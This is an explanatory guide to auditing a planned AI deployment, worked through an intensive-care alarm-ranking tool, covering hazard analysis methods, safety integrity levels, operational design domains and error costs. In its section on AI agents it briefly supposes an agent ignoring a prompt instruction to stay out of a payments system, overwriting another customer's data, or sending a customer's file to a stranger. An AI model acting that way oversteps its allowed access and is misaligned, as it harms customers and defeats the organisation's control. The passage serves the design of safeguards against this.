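# Auditing a planned AI deployment: safety-critical decisions, the cost of errors, data and human expertise

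## What an initial audit asks and when it takes place

An initial audit is a structured check of a planned use of artificial intelligence (AI) that an organisation makes before it commits to deploying the system. It examines what part the system will play in the work, what harm its errors could cause, what data it is based on, and who has the knowledge to design its role. The deployer is the organisation that will use the system in its own work, and the provider is whoever builds or sells it, so a hospital that writes its own software is both.

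Suppose a hospital wants a tool that ranks the alarms in its intensive care unit by urgency. According to *Alarm Management Competence in Clinical Nursing Practice*, one patient in an adult unit may set off about 820 alarms a day, with peaks of 1,503. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable, meaning that staff had to intervene to stop the patient getting worse. If both figures held on one unit, at most about 190 of each patient's 820 daily alarms would need action, and more than 600 would not. Staff exposed to so many alarms may respond late or not at all, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. A tool that puts the important alarms first is therefore appealing, but the hospital's auditors have four questions to answer before it signs a contract.

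### Four questions for one planned tool

They first ask which of the decisions the tool would affect are safety-critical. A decision point is a place in the workflow where someone or something chooses between actions. A ranked list of alarms affects several: which bed the nurse walks to, whether she calls a doctor, and how long the other patients wait. A decision is safety-critical if a wrong, late or missing outcome can cause serious harm that no independent safeguard reliably stops. If the monitors keep sounding as before, their alarms offer some protection against a bad ranking, but no protection remains if the list replaces the sound. The model in *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* ranks patients by their risk of deterioration. Its developers did not intend it to replace threshold alarms, because a ranking is the wrong tool for a rapid fall in blood oxygen.

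Auditors next consider how often the system is likely to err and how much harm the errors would do. A miss is a real case that the system doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a flag without a real case. A system that only ranks patients raises no flags, so nobody has to answer a false alarm, which the developers of the deterioration model count as an advantage. But if the nurse has time for five patients and the list puts the urgent one ninth, the effect is a miss. How often this happens depends partly on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is really present (here, under 23%). If the tool put 1% of the actionable alarms at the bottom of the list, a twelve-bed unit with 190 such alarms per patient a day would have about 23 misses a day. Whether 23 is tolerable depends on how bad each error is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.

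The third question is whether the data exist and are good enough. Klopfenstein's team at the Charité hospital in Berlin ran into several problems when they set out to prepare data for this kind of tool. The monitoring system kept its alarm logs for only 90 days, so the team regularly copied them to a USB stick. They counted almost 13.5 million alarm starts in intensive care between August 2019 and June 2021, but only one intensive care unit had complete logs for the whole period. The logs also recorded that an alarm had sounded but not whether it mattered. A system that learns from examples needs a reference answer (often called ground truth, or a label), which its developers treat as correct in training or testing. None existed, so the team wrote rules that count an alarm as actionable if the patient's record shows a relevant change in breathing support or medication within a set time. They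 left out repositioning the patient because staff document it badly or late. If a nurse rightly responds to an alarm by turning the patient over, the data can therefore label that alarm as needing no action, and a tool trained on such data may learn to give similar alarms low priority.

Those rules required people who know intensive care, and the last question is whether the hospital has such people for its own project. For an audit, a domain expert is someone with practised skill in the work itself. The Charité core team included two physicians, and six intensive care specialists joined for workshops and interviews. Even one word in a patient's record could need interpreting, since "Maske" could mean an oxygen mask or one of two masks for pressurised breathing support. Knowledge of the unit's routines matters as much as medical knowledge. For *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement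 real-time AI*, Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026) spent 25 hours over three days in a cardiothoracic intensive care unit before designing a risk-prediction tool for it. They watched the work and interviewed fourteen nurses, physicians and other clinicians. The staff wanted predictions that added clinical value without extra alarms, charting or clicking.

Such experts help to design the AI's role, which can be one of two broad kinds. In automation, the AI system makes or carries out the decision itself, for instance by silencing the alarms at the bottom of the list. In augmentation, it helps a person who still makes the decision. An augmentation function is one specific job that the AI does for that person, such as flagging, ranking, summarising or checking. This working definition is meant to make plans specific. For example, "ranking open alarms by the chance that the patient needs an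 intervention within ten minutes" is a function, and an auditor can ask for the data behind it, whereas "supporting nurses" is too vague to count.

### What other checks can tell a deployer

German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds no settled meaning for "algorithmic audit". In a law, the word "audit" may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous review by outsiders. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, defines auditing as a structured assessment of an entity's past or present behaviour against a predefined standard. A check of a plan barely fits that definition, because the system has not yet run at the deployer's site. The term is still defensible if the check keeps the discipline of an audit, with fixed questions, written evidence and some distance between those who ask and those who answer. A deployer who hears that a product "has passed an audit" should find out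 what kind of audit it was.

The evidence available before deployment is often the provider's own model evaluation, which measures the model on benchmarks or on data the provider held back from training. Such a test can show that the model is too weak to consider, but not how it will perform on a particular hospital's patients, with that hospital's monitors and staff. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the reasons: the model is one part of a longer chain of data and software, the incoming data drift over time, and users change their behaviour in response to the outputs.

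An impact assessment is closer to the initial audit. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a catalogue from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, describes it as a way to anticipate effects on areas such as equality, human rights and data protection, and a team can start one while it is still scoping the project. The deployer can use it to identify who could be harmed. But a team could finish one without discovering that the central station deletes its logs every 90 days.

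A conformity assessment establishes whether a product meets specified requirements before it enters the market. The EU AI Act requires one for high-risk systems. In certain cases, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, carries out the assessment (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). A pass gives the deployer reason to trust the provider's paperwork and testing for the use the provider declared. If the hospital plans a different use, the pass gives it little assurance.

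Only an audit of a running system yields evidence of what the system does to the deployer's own cases. That evidence may not settle much unless someone has set the criteria for judging it. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool in US criminal justice that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positive rates, while the developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups. The other drawback is timing, because external audits tend to come after the system has harmed people, as Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) observe in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review, found a similar tendency in research on auditing, where articles treat the deployment stage mainly in retrospect, as a matter of remedy and rollback.

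### Before the contract, and before the evidence

An initial audit should take place before an organisation buys or builds a system, because the plan is easiest to change then. The hospital can still drop the idea of silencing alarms, choose another provider or decide against the system altogether. It also has bargaining power that it will lose once it signs a contract. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a system at a public employment agency, recommends that public bodies make access to documentation, operational data and evaluation results a condition of procurement, because without it they may be unable to govern what they have bought.

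The evidence that early checks save money is weaker than their advocates suggest. In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) tried their procedure on two systems. One, a tool that recommends settings for a safety component, was close to market, and the auditors could no longer access the actual data or all the models from its development. The other, a care robot for elderly people, was so early in development that there were not yet enough records to audit, but the auditors could tell the developers what to start documenting. The team concluded that early auditing lowers the later cost of compliance, which is a sensible reading of the two cases, but they did not measure cost in either. Mökander cites a 2010 estimate that the cost of fixing a bug differs up to fifteenfold between testing and deployment, but his sentence assigns the higher cost to testing, which is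 the opposite of the point he is making. It is plausible that early checks save money, but the fifteenfold figure does not belong in a business case.

A deployer that audits early has no local performance evidence. Nobody yet knows how well the tool would rank this unit's alarms, or whether the night shift would look at the list. An initial audit can therefore show that a plan is unsound, but not that the system works. The deployer can gather some of the missing evidence during procurement. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* describes on-site test deployments and clinical scenarios that hospitals write for vendors to run. The rest of the evidence has to come later, which is one reason an audit may end in a limited trial or a list of conditions instead of a yes or no. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) likewise states that teams can deal with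 risks best if they identify them at the outset, and that they should reassess when, for example, the underlying model changes.

### Why decisions come before data

The questions come in this order (decisions, stakes, data, expertise) because data can only be judged good enough for a stated purpose. The Charité logs would serve well for counting alarms per shift on the one unit with complete records. The raw logs could not be used to train a tool to rank alarms by the need for action, because they held no reference answer. With the team's rules applied, they might support a ranking of alarms that staff answer with drugs or breathing support, but would still be misleading about other alarms.

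Stakes come before data because they determine how good the data have to be. Raji and colleagues work through two invented projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens reports of child abuse. Unrepresentative data leave some of the photo booth's customers without a picture, but in the screening tool they could contribute to a child's death or to the needless break-up of a family. Expertise comes last because the deployer cannot say which skills it lacks until it knows the decision and the state of the data, though domain experts have to be involved from the first question. Official guidance for buyers of hiring software, *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, likewise starts with the problem, the task and whether AI suits that task.

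There is a good case for starting with the data instead. Benbouzid and colleagues found that some systems cannot be audited because the logs and documents do not exist or nobody will grant access to them. They want auditors to check for this before planning anything. A hospital that spends six weeks mapping alarm decisions and then learns that it has only 90 days of logs has wasted most of that time. After one call to the people who run the monitors, it would have stopped the project or started saving logs instead.

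The two positions are compatible if the early check stays small. An hour spent asking whether records exist, how far back they go and whether the team may use them can be enough to stop a hopeless project on the first day. The answers should never be enough to approve a project, because a team that starts from a large archive may be tempted to pick whichever decision the archive happens to record and consider the stakes only afterwards.

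### Who should do it, and how independent they must be

CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), a post from the UK government's data ethics centre, distinguishes compliance assurance from risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard and requires an independent third party. Risk assurance is an open-ended inquiry into what could go wrong, for which outsiders may bring expertise but independence is not strictly required. Most of an initial audit is risk assurance, so the deployer's own staff can carry it out. They also know the work and can observe on site what happens when an alarm sounds, even at night.

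Mökander holds that even an internal auditor needs operational independence from the people under audit. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit and may end up managing the organisation's reputation. Verma and colleagues add that outsiders seldom find internal audits credible, partly because organisations rarely publish the results. For the alarm tool, a reasonable minimum would be that whoever proposed the purchase does not sign off the audit, that the provider supplies evidence but does not assess it, and that the findings go to someone above the project. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a corporate model for the last point, in which the head of audit draws up the audit plan and the board, or a committee acting for it, approves it.

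Access complicates the choice between insiders and outsiders. Vadlamani and colleagues describe internal teams as having the deepest view of a system and external researchers as seeing only its inputs and outputs. But by internal teams they mean those with access to the training pipeline. A hospital that buys its tool may know its own wards well but see no more of the model than an outside researcher does, and it has to get any further access through a contract with the provider.

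Under the UK toolkit, the audit team should include data, security and legal staff alongside domain experts and end users. The auditors in *Impact Matters!* (2026) take the further precaution of arranging briefings, before the main interviews, with independent experts in the field where the system will be used. For the alarm tool, an intensive care nurse from another hospital, with no stake in the purchase, could give such a briefing in an afternoon.

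### From company accounts to the audit before launch

Mökander traces AI auditing to two older practices, financial auditing and safety auditing. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety auditing grew out of the dangerous workplaces of the Industrial Revolution, as unions pressed employers for better conditions. For a long time financial auditors mainly verified past transactions. From the 1980s they also examined how an organisation worked, to catch risks before they caused losses, and the initial audit of an AI plan descends from that change. The accounting scholar Michael Power described the financial audit as a ritual that mainly produces comfort, and safety audits can become box-ticking that leaves people less careful than before.

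Raji and colleagues, a team largely from Google, brought these traditions to AI in 2020. From aerospace they took failure modes and effects analysis, a methodical search for ways a design could fail. From medical devices they took the principle that the intended use sets the level of scrutiny, because the same algorithm carries different risks when used to detect cats and when used to detect tumours. Their framework has five stages. In scoping, auditors review the system's purpose and likely social impact, with minimal contact with the system itself. In mapping, they identify and interview the people involved and begin the failure analysis. They then collect the documents on the data and model, and test the system against the failures they have ranked as most important. In the final stage, reflection, they compare the results with the organisation's declared principles and agree a plan to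 reduce the risks. Raji and colleagues suggest that the right result for the child-abuse tool may be to stall or cancel the project.

The framework is a design illustrated with invented examples, so it offers no evidence that organisations which follow it do less harm. Its auditors work inside the company that develops the product, and its testing stage requires a system that has already been built. A deployer auditing a plan can use the first stages almost unchanged, but has to replace much of the testing with questions to the provider and checks on its own records. Raji and colleagues do not cover how to decide which systems deserve a full audit, which they say is at each industry's discretion.

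## Finding the safety-critical decisions

A deployer can decide how closely to audit a plan by listing the decisions the system would affect and checking whether each could cause serious harm. Decisions within one project often need different levels of scrutiny. For example, a tool that forecasts demand for spare sensors and also suppresses alarms needs a close audit of how it handles alarms but very little scrutiny of its forecasts.

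### Mapping the present workflow

Auditors start by studying how staff work today, without the AI. They follow several cases from start to finish, both by day and at night, and write down every decision point, including choices to wait and settings that nobody has changed for years but somebody could. Each entry covers one person, one choice and one deadline, so "managing alarms", which involves dozens of each, is too broad. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute to the Council of Europe, uses the same order on a larger scale, with project teams describing the project, its use, its domain and its data before they analyse any risk.

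For each decision point, the auditors then record what the AI would output, what action would follow, who would take it, how fast, and what else would stop an error. Speed matters because a check that takes ten minutes cannot stop a decision that takes effect in one. Safeguards have to be described specifically enough to test, as in "the bedside monitor sounds below 85% oxygen whatever the tool does" rather than "staff will notice". Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the Norwegian classification society DNV, similarly argues in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) that an autonomous ship may misread its surroundings and choose a course that makes a collision more likely, so the rest of the system has to detect the error and step in.

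Suppose the hospital's plan for an alarm tool has grown since the first proposal, as plans do. Part of its map might look like this:

| Decision point | AI output | Action, person and time | What else would stop an error | Safety-critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which bed to go to first | Ranked list of alarms | Nurse walks to a bed within a minute | Bedside monitors still sound | No, as long as staff still respond to the sounds |
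| Whether an oxygen alarm sounds at once | Mute of up to 60 seconds | Tool acts alone, within a second | Nurses at the central screen may see the reading | Yes |
| Where to set a patient's alarm limits | Suggested limits, already filled in | Nurse confirms them; they hold for a 12-hour shift | A colleague may notice at handover | Yes |
| What to tell the next shift | Summary of the night's alarms | Incoming nurse plans from it within minutes | The full log, if somebody opens it | Yes, unless opening the log is routine |
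| When to reorder finger sensors | Forecast of use | Clerk orders within days | Weekly stock count | No |

### Applying the test

To fill in the right-hand column, auditors ask separately whether a wrong outcome, a late one or a missing one could cause serious harm. Product demonstrations show the system producing its output, so a team that has seen nothing else may never have considered what the ward does when the list freezes. Auditors also have to agree in advance what counts as serious. For a hospital, death and lasting injury clearly count. A benefits office might add the loss of a home or of several weeks' income.

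If serious harm is possible, the auditors name the independent safeguard that should reliably stop it, then work out on paper how that safeguard could fail. A safeguard isn't independent if it relies on the same sensor, database or screen as the AI, or on a person who looks only when the AI alerts them. It isn't reliable if it acts after the harm, or if nobody has evidence that it works. Auditors need this evidence for human reviewers too, since including them in a flowchart proves little. If the team doesn't know whether a safeguard is independent and reliable, the auditors should not count it until somebody finds out.

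The team should run the test on the workflow as it would be after deployment, because a new system can remove safeguards that nobody had listed as safeguards. If nurses come to trust the ranked list in the first row and stop reacting to the monitors, the decision in that row becomes safety-critical even though the software hasn't changed. Filling in the safeguard column twice, for the first week and for a year later, helps the team spot such changes.

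Almost every decision in a hospital may seem safety-critical, but the requirement to consider safeguards removes many of them from the list, such as the sensor orders. If most of the others remain, the workflow has few working safeguards, which the hospital would want to know even if it never bought the tool.

### Decisions hidden in advisory and clerical work

Teams are most likely to leave out entries where the AI seems only to advise or tidy up. They can't rely on legal labels such as "high-risk" to find these entries, because a law classifies whole uses of AI and the danger may lie in one function.

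Alarm filtering is the clearest case because the filter makes a decision that a person used to make. A nurse can overrule a bad recommendation, but she can't overrule a filter that silences an alarm without her knowledge.

Ranking a queue can have the same effect more slowly. A housing office might receive 60 urgent repair reports a day and be able to inspect 45. An AI system ranks them, and the bottom 15 wait until the next day, when 60 new reports arrive. If 45 of the new reports rank higher, the old ones wait again. A tenant who described a gas leak in vague words may never reach the front, although nobody decided to refuse her an inspection. A rule that sends every report older than two days to an inspector, whatever its rank, would be an independent safeguard.

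The dangerous error in a summary of a medical record is usually an omission. A doctor who reads one page instead of two hundred won't notice that the page leaves out a penicillin allergy. A pharmacist's check protects the patient if the pharmacist opens the allergy field in the original record, but not if the pharmacy system displays the same summary.

Whoever sets a default value makes a decision for everyone who doesn't change it. If a form fills in a body weight of 70 kg and nobody corrects it for a patient who weighs 45 kg, a dose calculated by weight will be 56% too high.

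To find such functions, auditors can take every output that staff describe as advisory or administrative and trace it to the person who acts on it, or fails to act. If that person's screen would look the same as usual when the output was wrong, the function belongs on the list of candidates.

### Three methods for finding hazards

Once auditors know which decisions are safety-critical, they need to find out how each could go wrong. Safety engineers have several methods for this, and the muting function in the table is simple enough to illustrate three of them. A clip on the patient's finger measures blood oxygen. When the reading drops below the limit, the tool predicts whether it will recover by itself. If the tool predicts a recovery, it holds back the alarm for up to 60 seconds.

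Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from each failure. The team lists every part, the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure, and how anyone would notice. The clip may slip and give a wrong reading. The prediction may be wrong, so that a real fall in oxygen triggers no alarm for a minute. The network may drop while a mute is in force, leaving the tool unable to lift it. Many teams score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores, but the product can mislead. A lethal failure that is rare and easy to notice might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, and a nuisance 4 × 5 × 4 = 80, so auditors should examine every severe entry whatever its total. FMEA is good for finding broken parts and missing backups. But the team considers failures one at a time, so the method misses harm that occurs when every part works as designed. For example, the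 mutes on four patients could expire within the same ten seconds, leaving two nurses with four alarms even though no part has failed.

Fault tree analysis works backward from the harm. The team puts one event at the top, such as "a patient's oxygen is dangerously low for a minute and nobody comes", and asks what could bring it about. Causes that are sufficient alone meet at an OR gate, and causes that have to coincide meet at an AND gate. Say the tool wrongly mutes 1 in 100 real falls in oxygen, and the nurses at the central screen overlook 1 in 50. If these errors are independent, they coincide in 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000 falls. But the screen shows readings from the same finger clip. If the clip gives a falsely normal value in 1 fall out of 500, the tool and the nurses miss it together, and the total is

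1/500 + (499/500 × 1/5,000) ≈ 1/455,

or eleven times the first estimate. This is what fault trees do best: they show that two safeguards are really one. Their weakness is that the team finds only the harms it thought to put at the top, and that the gates represent order and duration poorly. With a learned system the inputs are also doubtful. An average of 1 wrong mute in 100 could mean 1 in 10 for patients with poor circulation, whose readings may be harder for the nurses to interpret as well.

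System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a matter of control. The team draws who or what gives commands, what the commands act on and what information comes back. It then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the mute command:

- **Not given.** The tool lets a trivial alarm sound. One is harmless, but hundreds tire the staff.
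- **Wrongly given.** The tool mutes the alarm of a patient whose oxygen really is falling.
- **Mistimed.** The alarm sounds, a nurse sets off, and the tool then mutes it. She assumes that the patient has recovered and turns back.
- **Wrong duration.** The tool renews the mute each time it expires, so that 60 seconds become ten minutes.

The team looks for circumstances that could produce each case and writes a constraint against it, for instance that the tool may not mute the same patient's monitor twice within five minutes. STPA identifies the case of the nurse who turns back, which a list of broken parts would miss. It produces no probabilities, so the team can't use it to rank twenty unsafe commands by importance. It also covers only the commands in the diagram, so it misses the night porter who silences monitors by hand if nobody drew that in.

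Experts disagree about how far the older methods suit AI. Raji and colleagues built their audit framework around FMEA. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, rejects FMEA and fault trees for AI because engineers designed them for hardware whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same flaw produces the same failure until someone changes the design. Khlaaf adds that a system can do harm while meeting its specification exactly. Both arguments are sound objections to using FMEA to calculate how often a model will fail. They are weaker objections to using it to list what could happen on a ward, where clips, cables and power supplies do fail at random. A small team could sensibly apply STPA to each safety-critical decision, then draw a fault tree for each of the worst harms to check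 that the safeguards are independent, and use FMEA for the equipment.

### Safety integrity levels, and why learned systems fit them badly

The test for a safety-critical decision depends on the word "reliably", and industrial engineers have put numbers on it. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in response to a specific hazardous event. The standard sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often they may fail dangerously:

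| Level | Failure probability per demand, if needed at most once a year | Failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL 2 shutdown valve that operators need once in several years may thus fail between once in 1,000 and once in 100 demands. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, explains that the table stops at SIL 4 because the standard's committee considers 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

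The muting tool's failure rate would be far above any in the table. If it muted alarms of every kind and wrongly muted 1% of the 190 or so alarms per patient per day that need action, it would make about 0.08 errors an hour at each bed. SIL 1 allows fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about one every eleven years. Even if only one wrong mute in a hundred were dangerous, the tool's rate of dangerous failures would be about eighty times that limit.

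Better accuracy would not solve the problem, because the figures mean something different for software. According to the IEC draft, nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. Developers may still claim the target figure for a function if they meet all the standard's requirements, which include rigorous methods of specification, design and testing. Khlaaf observes that this route assumes engineers can determine what a system does through its design, whereas the design of a learned model fixes only how it learns. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, published by the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET, 2024), also finds a gap between the methods used to build AI and those that conventional safety standards recommend, and calls for alternative safety arguments to fill it.

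A provider might offer test results in place of a design argument. If a system fails in none of *n* independent trials, its failure probability is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the probability is less than 1 in 100, the upper limit for SIL 2, therefore takes about 300 faultless trials, and showing that it is less than 1 in 10,000, the upper limit for SIL 4, takes about 30,000. The trials have to resemble the deployer's own cases, and the count starts again when the provider retrains the model. Few deployers will have enough cases of rare emergencies. It is usually more practical to keep the AI outside the safety function and use a conventional device for protection.

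### What the newer standards propose

That division of labour is central to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469. It notes that mature safety standards don't deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It then gives an example of a classification with one scale for how a system uses the AI and another for how well existing standards fit the technology.

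On the scale of use, level A covers AI that works inside a safety-related system. The level is A1 if the AI can make automated decisions about the system's function and A2 if it can't, for example because it only runs diagnostics. Level B is divided in the same way and covers AI that engineers use only while developing such a system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because the designers have separated the two sufficiently. The scale of technology classifies AI by how far developers can build and review it using existing safety standards. They can do so fully for Class I, only partly for Class II, and not at all for Class III.

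*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. An AI system estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings and forecasts how the cloud will spread, so that operators can act before the hydrogen reaches 4% in air, the concentration at which it becomes flammable. If it does reach 4%, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves regardless of the forecast. The technical report suggests three protective designs: a backup without AI, a supervisor that confines the AI to safe actions, and several models whose outputs are combined by vote. The paper's design draws on these and adds a check on incoming data, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs and a human operator who can override the AI. It has no separate backup because the emergency shutdown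 is already independent of the AI.

The team assigns its forecast to level D, but level C seems the better fit. The forecast is meant to let operators avoid emergency shutdowns, and ISO/IEC give a change in the demand on a safety system as an example of level C. The forecast and the shutdown system also receive the same sensor readings, so a failed sensor could disable both. The level matters because an auditor who accepts level D would check only that the forecast is separate from the shutdown system, and would not ask, as level C requires, whether a reassuring forecast would make operators slower to stop a leak by hand.

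As of early December 2026, none of this has become a binding requirement. TR 5469 is still current, but it only offers guidance. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification with requirements, is in preparation. According to ISO/IEC's project entry, the comment period for the draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's 2026 entry still listed it as "in development". The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

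The 2025 draft of that edition covers Class I software, and Class II only together with TS 22440. It excludes Class III software but allows SILs for the hardware that runs software of any class. A deployer who reads "SIL 2" in a brochure for an AI product should therefore ask whether the claim applies to the model, the computer it runs on or a conventional safety device next to it.

These standards concern equipment, and the IEC draft doesn't treat human factors in detail. They don't set a safety integrity level for a housing office's repair queue, but the office can still apply the idea that a safeguard needs a stated failure rate and proof that it is separate from whatever it guards against.

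### The conditions under which a system may be used

A decision that is safe to support with AI on one hospital ward may be dangerous to support on another. Developers of automated vehicles address this problem by defining an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work. A car designed for motorways in clear weather should not be used on city streets in snow, however well it drives on the motorway.

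Khlaaf extends the concept to AI in general. Her version replaces roads and weather with five categories: the application, the people involved, the points where data enter and outputs leave, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at risk. A provider of a general-purpose model would have to assess each intended use separately. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than "vehicles" in general.

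For the alarm tool, a usable domain would need conditions that someone can check, such as adult patients, two named models of monitor, a reading at least every two seconds and no more than two patients per nurse. "Typical intensive care patients" would be too vague, because no one could tell when a patient had left the domain. Each condition also needs a way to detect a breach and an action to take when one occurs. An automated car that leaves its domain should move to a state of minimal risk, typically by stopping. For information systems, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes returning to an earlier stable state. On the ward, the simplest way to do this is to switch off all muting, so that the alarms sound as they did before.

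The deployer should compare this description with the conditions in which the provider tested the system. The hydrogen forecast is intended for the enclosed space around a ship's fuel tank. Since no open data existed for such a space, Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested it on releases in an open-ended rectangular channel, which they regard as a stand-in until better data arrive. A ship would therefore be outside the tested domain. A written domain also contains only the conditions that somebody thought of, so a patient can satisfy all of them and still be unlike anyone in the training data.

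### Permitted actions and tools for AI agents

The method so far assumes that auditors can list the decision points in advance, which they can't do for an AI agent, a system that plans its own steps and carries them out with software tools. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of a bank that hands loan approval to an agent. The bank's workflow map shows one decision, to approve or refuse, but the agent may make hundreds of calls to other software, each a small choice about which record to open, what to write into it or whom to contact. Even with only six tools, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible five-step sequences, and agents that resolve software issues often take more than 40 steps.

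Checking only the final decision would miss many of the errors an agent can make before reaching it. The agent could correctly refuse a loan but overwrite another customer's income at step 7. Huo and colleagues report that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. They advise organisations to set up trajectory recording before deployment and to test whole workflows in a realistic copy of the live environment, checking both the agent's answer and which files and database entries it changed.

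An initial audit can list the agent's tools, though not the sequences in which it might use them. For each tool, the auditors write down the worst the agent could do with it, which records or sums of money it could reach, whether anyone could undo the action, and who has to confirm it. They should also look at tools in pairs. Permission to read customer files is fairly harmless by itself, as is permission to send e-mail, but an agent with both can send a customer's file to a stranger. The list has to match the actual access rights of the agent's account. An agent might not follow an instruction in its prompt to leave the payments system alone, so the safeguard is to give its account no access to that system.

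The AAM/5C model shows how such a list can grow with trust. At its supervised level, the system recommends acts from an explicit, bounded catalogue and a person decides whether to carry them out. At the next level, it may carry out acts of low or moderate criticality itself but must refer anything outside its domain to people, who need enough capacity to handle the referrals. It may carry out high-criticality acts only at the highest level, and even then only within a bounded domain and subject to a rule on reversibility. At any of these levels, decisions can be divided as Huo and colleagues suggest, into those a person reviews before execution, those a person reviews afterwards, and those the agent may take alone. For the bank, reading a credit file might need no review, a request for a missing payslip could be reviewed afterwards in a weekly sample, and paying out the loan should need approval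 first.

The bank can ask the provider for figures on whether the agent respects such limits. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation when it should, and whether people can interrupt it. A low rate of unsafe actions is useful evidence only if the agent had the same tools and access rights in the tests as it would have at the bank.

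## Estimating what errors would cost

A deployer can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, by changing how readily the system raises a flag. To choose well, the deployer has to know roughly how much harm each kind of error does and how many of each to expect. Rough estimates can show that a plan would do more harm than good, even without local error counts.

### What makes an error costly

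How much an error matters depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. AI most obviously increases the number of people affected. For example, if a benefits office uses an AI system to calculate payments for 200,000 claims a year and 0.5% of the calculations are wrong, 1,000 households get the wrong amount. A caseworker who handles 800 claims with the same error rate gets four wrong.

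The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more it harms each household. An underpayment of £200 a month costs a family about £100 if the office finds it after two weeks, and £2,400 after a year. The office can pay the arrears, but it can't return a flat the family has lost in the meantime. Auditors should therefore ask who would notice each kind of error, and when. Underpaid claimants may complain, but overpaid claimants may not realise there was an error until the office demands the money back. In hiring, an employer rarely learns how well a wrongly rejected applicant would have done the job, so it will find such errors only if it re-examines a sample of rejections.

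The people harmed by an error are often not those who gain from the system. With the alarm tool, the hospital saves staff time, while nurses deal with false alarms and patients suffer when the tool misses a real one. Auditors should record the effects on each group separately, because a single total can show a gain even when patients have only lost. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* helps by sorting impacts into those on the organisation's business, staff, service users and reputation. Less helpfully, its examples of transferring a risk include telling users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk. Such a notice may shift the blame, but it doesn't reduce the danger to a patient whose alarm the tool has muted.

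Errors also do more damage when they coincide. Suppose that each of 50 benefits offices has a 2% chance, in any month, of getting its payments badly wrong. On average one office a month fails, whether the offices use separate systems or share one model. If the systems are separate and fail independently, the other offices can lend staff to the one in trouble. If all 50 share a model that fails everywhere at once, failures come about four years apart on average, but no office can help another when they happen. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), guidance from the Gradient Institute, observes that people and machines fail in different ways and that machines can operate at a scale no human could. A faulty update may reach every site overnight, while a tired caseworker affects only a few cases. Shared models can also remove second chances, since an applicant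 wrongly rejected by one employer's screening tool will probably be rejected by every other employer that uses it. A deployer can ask the provider how many sites run the same version and whether they all receive updates at the same time.

### From costs to an alert threshold

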